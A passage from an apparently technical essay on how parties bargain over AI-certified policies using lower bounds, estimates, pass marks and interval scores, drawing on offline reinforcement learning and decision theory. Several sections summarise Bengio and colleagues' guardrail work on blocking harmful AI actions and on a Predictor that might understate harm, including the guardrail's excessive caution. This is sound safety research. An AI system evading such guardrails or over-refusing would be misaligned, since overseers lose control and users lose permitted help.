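The parties may still pick the wrong policy, but there is a limit to what this can cost them. Let W be the quantity that the bargaining rule maximises, such as the product of gains for the Nash rule (zero if any gain is negative). The argument needs only that W never falls when a party's score rises. Let T be the truly best policy, which has the highest W on the true scores, and let C be the policy the parties choose because it has the highest W on the lower bounds. Then:

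- W(p(C)) ≥ W(l(C)), because no true probability is below its lower bound.
- W(l(C)) ≥ W(l(T)), because C has the highest W on the lower bounds.

So the loss, W(p(T)) − W(p(C)), is at most W(p(T)) − W(l(T)).

This limit depends only on how tight the bounds are for T. Even vacuous bounds on other policies would not change it, because a lower bound can understate a policy's satisfaction probability but never overstate it.

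In the example with policies A and B, A is truly best, but the parties choose B. Under the Nash rule they lose 0.640 − 0.5525 = 0.0875, and the limit on their loss is 0.640 − 0.395 = 0.245. They lose 0.15 under the egalitarian rule, where the limit is 0.30, and 0.10 under the utilitarian rule, where the limit is 0.31.

For the Nash rule, the limit is easier to interpret as a ratio. If the verifier proves at least 90% of each of two parties' true gains under T, the chosen policy achieves at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the highest possible product of their gains.

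The limit can't be tightened in general, because the egalitarian rule reaches it in the quarter-circle example with a ceiling, losing 0.707 − 0.500 = 0.207. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule loses more in the same example, where the smaller of the two true shares falls by 0.260, from 0.707 to 0.447. The limit doesn't apply to the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule because that rule divides each party's gain by the party's largest gain, and the verifier's bounds change that divisor. The limit would apply if the parties fixed the divisors before they saw any certificates.

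One weakness is that W measures the parties jointly, so a small loss in W can hide a larger loss for one party. In the example, party 2's probability is 0.15 lower under B than under A.

### The same argument in offline reinforcement learning

In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy from recorded data, such as hospital records, and can't test actions itself. The simplest method estimates how good each option is and picks the one with the highest estimate. Suppose the records contain one treatment that worked in 80% of 10,000 cases, and 20 rare treatments that doctors tried four times each. If each rare treatment works half the time, there is a 72% chance that at least one of them worked in all four cases. The simple method would then choose that treatment over the better one.

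A *pessimistic* method subtracts a margin of error from each estimate before comparing them. With 99% margins from Hoeffding's inequality, the common treatment scores about 0.78 and a rare one can score at most 0.24.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, bounded the loss from pessimistic decisions over many steps. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the estimated value of each action. If the penalties are large enough to cover the estimation errors everywhere, the loss relative to the best policy is at most twice the total penalty expected along that policy's path. The factor is two because an estimate may already be too low by the full penalty before the algorithm subtracts the penalty. Errors on actions that the best policy never takes don't add to the bound.

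Jin and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. This result covers linear Markov decision processes, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a known set of features. The two results match up to factors that depend mainly on the number of features and steps.

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give the two-step argument above for a single choice between options, using confidence bounds instead of proofs. They explain that a method based on plain estimates needs good data on every candidate policy, while a pessimistic one needs good data only on the policy it has to compete with. The textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts this in terms of the sample size the pessimistic method needs, which grows with how poorly the data cover the best option and not with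 the number of options.

These results are mostly about average reward, but some parties care more about rare disasters. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2026) extends the guarantee to a broad class of risk measures, including the average outcome in the worst few per cent of cases. The loss shrinks with the square root of the sample size, as it does for average reward. A party that minds a long blackout much more than a short one could therefore use such a measure as its score.

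The loss limit carries over to verification because it requires only l ≤ p, which a sound verifier guarantees without any assumptions about data. The optimality result doesn't carry over because it assumes a fixed dataset, whereas a verifier can often tighten a bound by running for longer.

### Computing the certified frontier

To bargain over lower bounds, the parties need to know which combinations of bounds are possible. One way to find out is to write the world model as an interval Markov decision process. This has a finite set of states, a starting state and a set of actions in each state, but its transition probabilities are known only as intervals. After the policy picks an action, the imagined adversary, called nature, picks any probabilities that lie in the intervals and add up to 1. If a requirement is to reach certain target states, its certified lower bound is the probability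 of reaching them when nature makes this as unlikely as possible.

Hahn and colleagues give an algorithm that decides whether some policy can guarantee a desired combination of scores:

1. Turn each requirement into a reward of 1, which the system earns the first time it reaches the target. The expected reward then equals the probability of reaching it. The model has to track which targets the system has already reached, so n requirements can multiply the number of states by 2ⁿ.
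2. Give each requirement a weight, and look for the policy with the highest weighted sum of rewards in the worst case.
3. Find this policy by value iteration. Start with a value of 0 for every state and update the values repeatedly. For each action, nature puts as much probability as the intervals allow on the next states with the lowest values. The policy then takes the action that has the highest value after nature's choice. Stop when the values barely change.
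4. Calculate the policy's score on each requirement and record the scores as a point. Lotteries between policies achieve all the points in between.
5. If the recorded points don't yet cover the desired combination, choose weights that separate it from them and return to step 2. If even the best policy's weighted sum is below that of the desired combination, no policy can guarantee it.

The same loop can approximate the whole frontier by trying many weights.

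Step 4 can overstate a party's lower bound if it follows Hahn and colleagues' 2017 pseudocode. There, nature chooses the probabilities that minimise the weighted sum, and the algorithm scores every requirement under those probabilities, even though a requirement's own worst case can be lower. Suppose an action leads to state x with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and otherwise to state y. Party 1 wants x and party 2 wants y. With equal weights, the sum is the same whatever nature chooses, so nature might choose 0.5 and each party would get a score of 0.5. The correct lower bound for each party is 0.4.

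For bargaining, the verifier should therefore fix the policy and repeat the worst-case calculation separately for each requirement. *Policy Synthesis for Interval MDPs via Polyhedral Lyapunov Functions* (Monir and Soudjani, 2026) defines worst-case performance this way. Recalculating makes the bounds valid, but the search may still have missed policies with better guarantees for individual requirements, because it was maximising a different quantity.

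Hahn and colleagues' example with actions a and b illustrates a frontier. Each action has a guaranteed probability of reaching state t and earns a reward, and the frontier is the straight line between (1/3, 3) for a and (2/5, 1) for b. If party 1 wants to reach t, party 2 wants the reward and the fallback is (0, 0), the Nash rule selects a because the product of its probability and reward is 1, compared with 0.4 for b. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule selects a lottery that chooses b with probability 0.2. The egalitarian and utilitarian rules would first need a common scale for the probability and the reward.

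Hahn and colleagues also computed a frontier for a robot that has to reach a target without hitting obstacles or travelling too far. They divided its surroundings into 204 cells. The transition probabilities became intervals because the robot could start anywhere in a cell, so a finer grid should narrow them. One strategy on the frontier reaches the target with a probability of at least 0.95 in an expected 50 moves or fewer. Another lowers that bound to 25 moves but guarantees a probability of only 0.66. In simulation, 500 runs of each strategy were consistent with its guarantees. The experiments took a few seconds on a laptop.

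Larger models may be much harder, since the algorithm's running time can grow exponentially with the size of the model and the number of requirements. Monir and Soudjani search directly for a policy whose scores are close to given targets, without computing the frontier. This would suit parties who already know roughly what compromise they want.

The egalitarian rule doesn't need the whole frontier either, because the parties can maximise the smallest score directly. But *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the subject, notes that some solutions to this problem can be improved for one objective without worsening the others. At least one solution can't be improved this way, so the parties should break ties in favour of such a solution.

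### Proving a gain over the fallback

If the verifier examines the policy and the fallback separately, a party's gain is proved only if the policy's lower bound is at least as high as the fallback's upper bound. A deal approved by comparing the two lower bounds instead can harm someone.

Suppose the parties are considering whether to replace an existing controller:

| | Party 1: certified interval | Party 1: true score | Party 2: certified interval | Party 2: true score |
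|---|---|---|---|---|
| New policy | [0.88, 0.92] | 0.90 | [0.70, 0.80] | 0.72 |
| Existing controller | [0.70, 0.75] | 0.73 | [0.60, 0.90] | 0.85 |

The new policy lowers party 2's true satisfaction probability by 0.13. But the lower bounds rise by 0.18 for party 1 and 0.10 for party 2, so if the parties compare only those bounds, both should agree to it. The test catches this because party 2's lower bound of 0.70 is well below the controller's upper bound of 0.90, even though party 1 has a proved gain of 0.88 − 0.75 = 0.13.

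The loss limit still holds if the parties bargain over proved gains, but it becomes W on the true gains under T minus W on the proved gains under T. Uncertainty about the fallback therefore weakens it. If the verifier has no upper bound for the fallback, u is 1, so no policy can have a proved gain above zero.

The test can also reject deals that would help everyone. Suppose a requirement depends on how a crowd behaves. If the crowd stays calm, the new policy satisfies it with probability 0.90 and the existing controller with 0.85. If the crowd panics, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.55. The new policy is better by 0.05 either way, but it fails the test because its lower bound of 0.60 is below the controller's upper bound of 0.85.

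A verifier can avoid this problem by bounding the difference between the two policies within each possible world. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) does this for a single objective. Its method improves on the existing policy where the model is accurate and keeps the existing policy elsewhere. They show that solving the problem exactly is NP-hard, so probably intractable for large models, but a simple approximation did significantly better than standard methods in several test domains. The main benefit of such comparisons, which Jiang and Xie describe, is that the new policy is never worse than the old one as long as the true model is among those considered. With several parties, the verifier would have to bound the difference for each requirement.

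### When the best policy is hard to verify

The loss limit is weak if the verifier can prove little about the best policy. In the earlier example with a complicated policy and a simple one, the complicated policy satisfies each requirement with probability 0.90, but its lower bounds are only 0.50. Under the Nash rule, the parties choose the simple policy and lose 0.81 − 0.36 = 0.45. The limit is 0.81 − 0.25 = 0.56, which is large compared with the best possible product of 0.81. If the bounds for the best policy are vacuous, the limit equals the best possible product, which the loss can't exceed anyway.

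One answer is that the argument works for any policy in place of T. The chosen policy's true value is at least the certified value of every alternative, so the parties need only one good policy that is easy to verify. Suppose a third policy satisfies each requirement with probability 0.85 and has a certified lower bound of 0.83 for each. The parties then choose a policy whose true product is at least 0.83 × 0.83 = 0.689, so they lose at most 0.121. Jiang and Xie make the same point about options with little data.

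This doesn't help if all the good policies are hard to verify. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes the same drawback in offline learning, where a pessimistic policy avoids situations with little data even if their true value might be high. Wan and colleagues point out that assuming the worst where data are missing favours policies close to the one that produced the data. A verifier could similarly favour policies like those its methods were built for.

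The parties also can't calculate the limit, because they don't know which policy is truly best or what its true scores are. If the verifier proves upper bounds too, they can calculate a different limit. No policy's true W is above the highest W calculated from the upper bounds, so the loss is at most that highest value minus W(l(C)). For policies A and B under the Nash rule, this limit is 0.729 − 0.504 = 0.225. If the limit is large, the parties might be giving up a much better policy, but they can't tell from the limit whether they are.

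### When the bounds are statistical

If the lower bounds come from sampling, some of them may be too high. Suppose the parties compare 1,000 policies on five requirements, and each of the 5,000 bounds has up to a 1% chance of being too high. They should expect up to 50 wrong bounds, and choosing the policy with the best scores makes them more likely to pick one with a wrong bound. Each party's guarantee and the loss limit both depend on the chosen policy's bounds being valid, and 99% confidence in each individual bound doesn't ensure that.

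The usual remedy is to make all the bounds hold at once, which Jin and colleagues build into their definition of a valid penalty. For a 1% chance that any of the 5,000 bounds is wrong, each one may have a failure probability of only 0.000002. With 10,000 simulated runs per policy, Hoeffding's inequality then requires a margin of about 0.026, compared with 0.015 for a single bound. Reducing the margin to 0.015 would take about 28,500 runs per policy. This increase is manageable because the number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the number of bounds.

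An algorithm that searches a continuous range of policies compares infinitely many, so the parties can't count the bounds. Wan and colleagues instead use a measure of how complex the set of policies is. Jiang and Xie describe another method, which uses the data to find a set of world models that contains the true one with high probability, then takes each policy's worst case over that set. If the true model is in the set, the bounds for all policies and requirements hold at the same time, however many there are.

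The parties could also choose a policy with one batch of simulations and certify it with a fresh batch. The new bounds would have to hold simultaneously only for the chosen policy's five requirements. This restores each party's guarantee with little extra simulation, but it doesn't restore the loss limit, because errors in the first batch may have led the parties to reject a better policy.

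## The case for ranking policies by best estimates and using certificates as a pass mark

Stakeholders could use certified bounds to set a pass mark instead of to score policies. They would agree on a minimum that a policy's certified lower bound must reach on every requirement before anyone may deploy it. They would then bargain over the policies that pass, scoring each one by the best available estimate of its true satisfaction probabilities. Every party is then guaranteed the pass mark, but not the higher guarantee it might get by bargaining over lower bounds.

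The main argument for this arrangement is that a lower bound depends on the proof as well as the policy. If two policies satisfy a requirement equally often, the one that is easier to verify gets the higher bound, even though no party asked for ease of verification.

Suppose an existing controller satisfies each of two requirements with probability exactly 0.90, and the parties use 0.90 as both the fallback and the pass mark. They can replace the controller with a neural network or a simpler rule-based policy:

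| | Party 1: lower bound | Party 1: estimate | Party 2: lower bound | Party 2: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Rule-based policy | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

Both policies pass. The rule-based policy has better lower bounds for both parties, so all four bargaining rules select it when applied to the bounds. With the estimates, the Nash rule selects the neural network, because 0.05 × 0.07 = 0.0035 is more than 0.07 × 0.04 = 0.0028. The egalitarian and utilitarian rules also select the network, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives it a probability of 0.6 in a lottery between the two policies.

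If a better proof method raises the network's bound for party 2 from 0.91 to 0.96, the Nash rule on lower bounds switches to the network (0.0024 against 0.0018), even though neither policy has changed. The choice based on estimates stays the same unless the new proof gives the parties a reason to revise those estimates.

A cautious bound on one input can also make the conclusion less cautious. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, describe how the newborn daughter of one of them tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder. The test was experimental and had given about 13,000 correct negatives and no false positives. The baby's chance of having the disorder was 1.8% using a 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate, but 5.3% using their best estimate of that rate. Bargainers make a similar mistake if they score the fallback by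 its lower bound. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that pessimism compounds when people combine such bounds, which can make comparisons between options incoherent.

### Where the estimates come from

Simulation is the simplest source of best estimates, and it has sampling error but no verifier slack. With 10,000 runs, an estimate near 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.002, small enough to tell 0.94 from 0.97 even if the best provable bounds are much lower.

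Where there is model ambiguity, a simulation also needs probabilities that the model doesn't supply. Bayesian methods provide them by giving each of several candidate world models, or theories, a prior probability, then raising the probability of the theories that predicted the data well. The updated probabilities are called the posterior. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would reason this way and favour simple theories that fit the data.

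The best estimate of a policy's satisfaction probability is its average across the theories, weighted by their posterior probabilities. If a policy satisfies a requirement with probability 0.98 under a theory with posterior probability 0.9, and with probability 0.80 under the only alternative, the estimate is 0.962. A lower bound that held under both theories would be 0.80.

### The Bayesian oracle

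*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives a cautious bound from the same kind of posterior. It assumes that one of a set of theories is right, but we don't know which. The average prediction can miss a danger that only the right theory predicts. The most pessimistic prediction can't understate the danger, but it may come from a theory the data have almost ruled out.

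Their method therefore considers only plausible theories:

1. Rank the theories by posterior probability.
2. Keep a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it.
3. Block an action if any of the remaining theories puts the probability of harm above a set limit.

If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory stays in the set at every step. While it does, the highest harm probability in the set is a valid upper bound on the true harm probability. The observations don't have to be independent, but the true theory has to be among the candidates and have a nonzero prior probability. With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 0.05, this condition requires α to be below about 0.00005.

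A simpler version assumes independent observations from a fixed distribution. It picks the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and harm probability, and uses that theory's harm probability as the bound. Bengio and colleagues prove that this bound is valid after enough observations, but they don't establish how many are needed.

They tested both methods on a simulated gambling machine with 10 arms. An arm's average reward depended on how many of its features matched a hidden list, and a reward above a certain threshold blew up the machine and ended the episode. The agent favoured arms with a high expected reward under its posterior, and a guardrail blocked any arm that seemed too likely to cause an explosion. This is close to ranking by estimates with a pass mark, except that the agent ranked arms by reward and the pass mark was for safety.

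Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with α near 0 blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the plain posterior average. That guardrail prevented all explosions under strict limits but allowed many under looser ones. The guarantee requires a very small α, so in this test the parties to a pass mark would have had to accept little reward or give up the guarantee. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, along with the difficulty of computing posteriors and the errors of any neural network that approximates them.

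A follow-up, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), relies more heavily on estimates. It proposes training a "Predictor" to approximate the posterior. A guardrail would withhold an answer if the Predictor estimated that releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount compared with not answering. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions about how the Predictor is trained, training is unlikely to produce one that causes serious harm through a coordinated pattern of underestimates. The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation. It also measures safety relative to the posterior, which may be wrong, and the paper's claims about accuracy hold only in the limit.

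ARIA's programme made a similar change when Dalrymple widened it from sound bounds to include estimates with only asymptotic guarantees. One of the methods he wanted combines learned probabilistic reasoning with an adversarial search for the worst case among the possibilities the world model leaves open. Such estimates are well suited to ranking, where an error leads at worst to a poorer choice among policies that have passed. They are less suited to the pass mark, because a search that stops too early can pass a policy that should fail.

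There may sometimes be no single best estimate. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives the example of a founder who asks an AI system how likely her startup is to succeed. A forecast of 0.9 may attract the investors she needs to succeed, while a forecast of 0.1 may drive them away. Either forecast would be accurate once published, so a system that picks one is partly choosing the outcome. Heitzig proposes that the system instead report a set of probabilities, using a rule fixed in advance.

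### Failures too rare to simulate

Simulation is least informative about rare disasters. A policy that fails with probability f has a (1 − f)ⁿ chance of completing n independent runs without failing. This chance falls to 5% when f is about 3/n, so n clean runs give a 95% upper bound on f of roughly 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that surgeons use this rule, when n is above 30, for complications they hadn't yet seen.

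To claim a failure probability of at most one in a million, the parties need about three million runs without a failure. At one second per run, that takes a single machine 35 days. If one run fails, they need about 4.7 million runs in total.

Ranking policies is just as hard. If one policy fails once in 100,000 runs on average and another once in 10 million, there is a 90% chance that neither fails in 10,000 runs each. Their estimated failure rates are then equal, although one policy fails 100 times as often.

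A pass mark handles this kind of requirement better than a score does, if a verifier can prove that a policy meets the mark. The two policies' satisfaction probabilities differ by only about 0.00001, so with a fallback of 0 the difference would hardly affect the bargaining, even if the estimates were perfect. A pass mark of 0.999999 would exclude the more dangerous policy.

When there are no failures, Bayesian estimates can still be above zero, but they depend heavily on the prior. Winkler and colleagues consider a new X-ray contrast agent that has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. If every reaction rate is equally likely beforehand, the estimated rate is 0.59%. If the prior reflects experience with an older agent, which caused reactions in 0.15% of patients, the estimate is 0.022%, about 27 times lower. Parties who bargain over such estimates would first have to agree on a prior.

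### The optimizer's curse

The highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high, because an option is more likely to come out on top if the error is in its favour. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. With three equally good options and independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by 0.85 standard deviations on average. The overstatement shrinks as the true values move further apart. When they are one standard deviation apart, it is 0.54, according to a correction that Smith and Winkler published in 2007; the original paper gave 0.22. At that spacing, the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time.

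If three policies each satisfy a requirement with probability 0.90 and each is simulated 1,000 times, the highest of the three estimates overstates the true probability by about 0.008 on average. With 1,000 equally good policies, the average overstatement is about 0.03.

The curse doesn't necessarily lead to a bad choice, since it doesn't matter which of several equally good policies is chosen. But it can make a policy look better than the fallback when it is worse. It can also hurt the party whose requirement has the noisier estimates, because that party's score is likely to be overstated by more and the egalitarian rule may then give it too little. The pass mark limits the harm because an inflated estimate can't make a policy pass.

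The standard remedy is to shrink each estimate towards a prior mean, and to shrink noisy estimates more. With normal distributions, the shrunken estimate is m + w(x − m), where x is the original estimate, m is the prior mean and w = τ²/(τ² + σ²). Here τ is the standard deviation of true values across policies and σ is the standard deviation of the estimate's error. If the prior is right, the winner's shrunken estimate is correct on average, no matter how many policies the parties compare.

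Shrinkage can change the winner, as *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out. Suppose m = 0.80 and τ = 0.05. An estimate of 0.92 with an error of 0.10 shrinks to 0.824, while one of 0.87 with an error of 0.01 shrinks only to 0.867 and wins. A policy can therefore still win partly because it is easy to measure, which weakens the original argument against ranking by bounds. Uncertainty always reduces a policy's lower bound, but shrinkage can raise an uncertain estimate, such as from 0.70 to 0.78 when the error is 0.10.

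How well the remedy works depends on the prior. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) reports that its version reduced bias more than existing methods in simulations and in evaluations at Meta, even when its modelling assumptions were substantially wrong. A company with many past results can check its prior against them, but stakeholders worried about a disaster that has never happened have no such record. The contrast-agent example suggests that their choice of prior could matter more than the data.

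### Where to set the pass mark, and who sets it

In the example with the neural network and the rule-based policy, the pass mark can decide the outcome. With a mark of 0.90, both policies pass and the parties choose the network under the Nash rule. With a mark of 0.92, the network fails on party 2's requirement, so the parties choose the rule-based policy, as they would if they ranked by bounds. With a mark of 0.95, neither policy passes, and the parties keep the existing controller even though it doesn't meet the mark either. When a policy's bound is near the mark, the choice still depends on how good the proofs are.

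This last outcome is a reason to set the pass mark relative to the fallback. Bengio and colleagues (2026) do something similar by measuring the harm from an answer against the harm from withholding it. They note that this works only if withholding is the safe option, and that the threshold needs separate analysis when it isn't. With a hospital's power supply, for example, doing nothing can be as dangerous as acting.

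The parties also have to decide whether the pass mark applies to each action or to the whole deployment. In the gambling-machine experiment, if the limit on the probability of an explosion is 0.1 per action, 25 actions at that limit would cause an explosion 93% of the time. Keeping the total risk below 5% would require a limit of about 0.002 per action. The 2026 paper therefore has two thresholds, one for each answer and one for the whole deployment.

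It treats the second threshold as a value judgement and leaves people to define harm. Dalrymple listed deliberation about acceptable risks, bargaining solutions and go/no-go decisions as separate tasks, which fits a pass mark followed by bargaining. Neither that thesis nor Ammann's later version proposes a number.

Stakeholders who set the pass mark after seeing the certificates could choose it to get the policy they want. Party 1 does better under the rule-based policy, so it could insist on a mark of 0.92 and present this as concern for party 2's safety. Party 2's guarantee would rise from 0.91 to 0.93, but its estimated probability would fall from 0.97 to 0.94. Agreeing on the marks before the verifier runs would make this harder, as would letting each party lower the mark for its own requirement.

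## The case for keeping both ends of the interval

Parties that bargain over lower bounds ignore the upper bounds the verifier has proved. In the example with policies A and B, party 2's lower bound is 0.10 higher under B, but its upper bound is 0.20 higher under A. The parties could use best estimates to decide which difference matters more, but those require simulations or priors that they may lack or disagree on. They could instead bargain over the certified intervals, which contain exactly what the verifier has proved. They would then need a way to compare overlapping intervals, a problem that also arises in games with interval payoffs.

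### The Hurwicz weight

The simplest way to use both ends of the interval is to combine them into one number. In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring an option by a weighted average of its best and worst cases. For a certified interval [l, u], the *Hurwicz score* is αu + (1 − α)l, where the *Hurwicz weight* α ranges from 0, which gives the lower bound, to 1, which gives the upper bound.

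The formula may look arbitrary, but Huynh, Hu and colleagues, in *On Decision Making under Interval Uncertainty*, prove that a ranking of intervals must have this form if it meets four conditions:

- It compares every pair of intervals, and the comparisons are transitive.
- An interval that lies entirely at or above another ranks at least as high, and strictly higher if there is a space between them.
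- Small changes don't cause jumps: if one interval ranks at least as high as another all along a sequence of pairs, it also does so in the limit.
- Multiplying all scores by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, doesn't change the ranking.

The proof is short.

1. An exactly known score is an interval of width zero. By the second condition, exact scores rank in their usual order.
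2. The interval [0, 1] ranks at least as high as an exact 0 and no higher than an exact 1. Let α be the point where exact scores stop ranking at or below [0, 1]. Scores just below α rank no higher than the interval, and scores just above it rank no lower. By the third condition, [0, 1] and α rank equally.
3. Multiplying [0, 1] by u − l and then adding l turns it into [l, u]. The same operation turns α into l + α(u − l). By the fourth condition these two still rank equally, and l + α(u − l) is the Hurwicz score.

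The argument relies most on the fourth condition. It is natural for money, where the choice shouldn't depend on whether a company counts its profits in dollars or euros. It is less obvious for probabilities, since 0 and 1 have fixed meanings. Under this condition, a party that is indifferent between [0, 0.2] and an exact 0.08 must also be indifferent between [0.8, 1] and an exact 0.88. Someone who becomes more cautious as near-certain safety becomes possible would violate the condition, but that caution isn't obviously unreasonable.

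A Hurwicz score also ignores everything between the two ends. Suppose that, in the three worlds the world model allows, one policy satisfies a requirement with probability 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, and another with probability 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. Both have the interval [0.5, 0.9], so they tie at every weight, although the first is better in the second world and equal in the others. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains how Hurwicz derived such rules from a few plausible axioms, and points out that requiring the first policy to win makes the axioms inconsistent. *Decision Making Under Interval Uncertainty* (Tuan, Kreinovich and Nguyen, 2019) describes all the ways of extending the criterion to break its ties.

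### Bargaining over Hurwicz scores

In *How to Make a Solution to a Territorial Dispute More Realistic*, Afravi and Kreinovich study how several sides can divide a disputed territory when each side knows only a lower and an upper bound on what each piece of land is worth to it. They replace each side's utility in the Nash rule with its Hurwicz score, using that side's own weight, and maximise the product of these scores. If the sides have the same bounds and differ only in their weights, the more optimistic side gets the land whose value is more uncertain relative to its lower bound.

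The parties can't divide a policy like land, but the formula carries over. With a fallback of (0, 0) and the same weight for both parties, the products for the two policies are:

- A: (0.79 + 0.02α) × (0.50 + 0.40α)
- B: (0.84 + 0.02α) × (0.60 + 0.10α)

The Nash rule selects B at weights below about 0.47, as it does on lower bounds, and A at weights above that, as it does on the true scores. The egalitarian rule switches at 0.33 and the utilitarian rule at 0.50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule selects B up to a weight of 0.33. Above that, it selects a lottery in which A's probability is 0.55 at a weight of 0.5 and 0.79 at a weight of 1.

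A weight of 0.5 therefore gives the right answer under the Nash rule, but only narrowly (0.560 against 0.5525). No single weight recovers the true scores, because Party 2's true score is three quarters of the way up its interval under A and halfway up under B.

### When the verifier proves only a lower bound

Many certificates are one-sided, so u is 1 for want of anything better. Hurwicz scores then can do more harm than lower bounds.

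Suppose again that the feasible outcomes lie on the quarter circle p₁² + p₂² = 1 and that the fallback is known to score 0 for both parties. The verifier computes p₁ exactly. For requirement 2, it proves a lower bound of l₂ = 0.8p₂ but no upper bound, so the upper end of the interval is 1. When the parties bargained over lower bounds, this proportional gap left the Nash outcome at (0.707, 0.707). With a weight of 0.5 on each end, party 2's score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8p₂ = 0.5 + 0.4p₂. The parties maximise p₁ × (0.5 + 0.4p₂), and setting the derivative to zero gives 0.8p₂² + 0.5p₂ − 0.4 = 0. The outcome is about (0.888, 0.461), which strongly favours the requirement that is easy to verify.

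Party 2 loses because the missing upper bound gives it credit for 0.5 under every policy, including the worst. The Nash rule responds to percentage gains, and a 1% rise in p₂ now raises party 2's score by only about 0.36% at the original outcome. More optimism makes this worse:

| Hurwicz weight | Nash outcome (p₁, p₂) |
|---|---|
| 0 | (0.707, 0.707) |
| 0.1 | (0.739, 0.673) |
| 0.5 | (0.888, 0.461) |
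| 0.9 | (0.996, 0.088) |

The other rules also favor party 1 at a weight of 0.5. The egalitarian outcome is (0.760, 0.650), the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome is (0.814, 0.581) and the utilitarian outcome is (0.928, 0.371). If the verifier can't prove anything about requirement 2, that requirement's interval is [0, 1] for every policy and its score is always 0.5. The Nash rule then selects (1, 0), so scoring party 2 optimistically leaves it with no protection.

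Most of the damage comes from treating the two requirements differently. If the parties also ignore the upper bound for requirement 1 and set u₁ to 1, the Nash outcome is (0.741, 0.671).

The tilt also depends on what the parties know about the fallback. If they know only that party 2's fallback score lies somewhere in [0, 1], its Hurwicz score at a weight of 0.5 is 0.5, which cancels the unearned credit. Party 2's gain is then 0.4p₂, and the outcome returns to (0.707, 0.707). At other weights, the outcome depends on how the parties calculate the gain. They can subtract the fallback's Hurwicz score from the policy's, or they can take the Hurwicz score of the gain's own interval. That interval runs from the policy's lower bound minus the fallback's upper bound to the policy's upper bound minus the fallback's lower bound. The two methods agree only at a weight of 0.5, unless the fallback's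 score is exact.

### Dominance and maximality

Other rules discard clearly worse policies and leave the rest unranked. They come from the theory of imprecise probabilities, which describes uncertainty with a set of probability distributions instead of one. Troffaes (2018) compares the main rules in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*.

- *Interval dominance* discards an option if its upper bound is below another option's lower bound.
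- *Maximality* discards an option if some other option has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set.
- *E-admissibility* keeps an option only if it is the best one under at least one distribution in the set.

Troffaes illustrates them with bets on a coin that lands heads with a probability between 0.28 and 0.70.

| Bet | Payoff on heads | Payoff on tails | Expected payoff | First rule to discard it |
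|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | [1.12, 2.80] | None |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | [1.20, 2.88] | None |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | [2.28, 2.70] | None |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | [1.25, 2.30] | Interval dominance |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | E-admissibility |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | [0.93, 2.78] | Maximality |

Bets 1 and 6 have almost the same interval, yet bet 1 is better by at least 0.02 whatever the coin's bias. Interval dominance doesn't rank bet 1 above bet 6 because it compares the worst case of one bet with the best case of the other, and these occur at different biases. Maximality does, because it uses the difference between the two bets at each bias. It would also have favoured the new policy over the existing controller in the earlier example with the crowd.

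Bet 5 has the highest lower bound, so a rule based on lower bounds chooses it. But it is never the best bet, because at every possible bias bet 1, 2 or 3 has an expected payoff of at least 2.4. A lottery that picks bet 2 with probability 0.2 and bet 3 with probability 0.8 pays 2.4 on average whether the coin lands heads or tails. The case for lower bounds is therefore weaker if the parties can't use lotteries, or if they bound a lottery by averaging the bounds of its parts, which gives only 2.06 for this lottery.

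These rules don't help much in choosing between A and B. The Nash product of the parties' scores lies in [0.395, 0.729] under A and in [0.504, 0.602] under B. These intervals overlap, so interval dominance discards neither policy. Maximality can't do better unless the verifier bounds the difference between the policies directly. With separate intervals, the best provable lower bound on the difference is one policy's lower bound minus the other's upper bound, so maximality gives the same result as interval dominance.

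Direct comparison also takes a lot of computation. Troffaes counts two bounds per option for interval dominance and one bound per ordered pair of options for maximality. For 1,000 policies, interval dominance therefore needs 2,000 bounds and maximality needs 999,000. Troffaes suggests using interval dominance as a quick first filter, which is safe because it never discards an option that the stricter rules would keep.

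### Minimax regret

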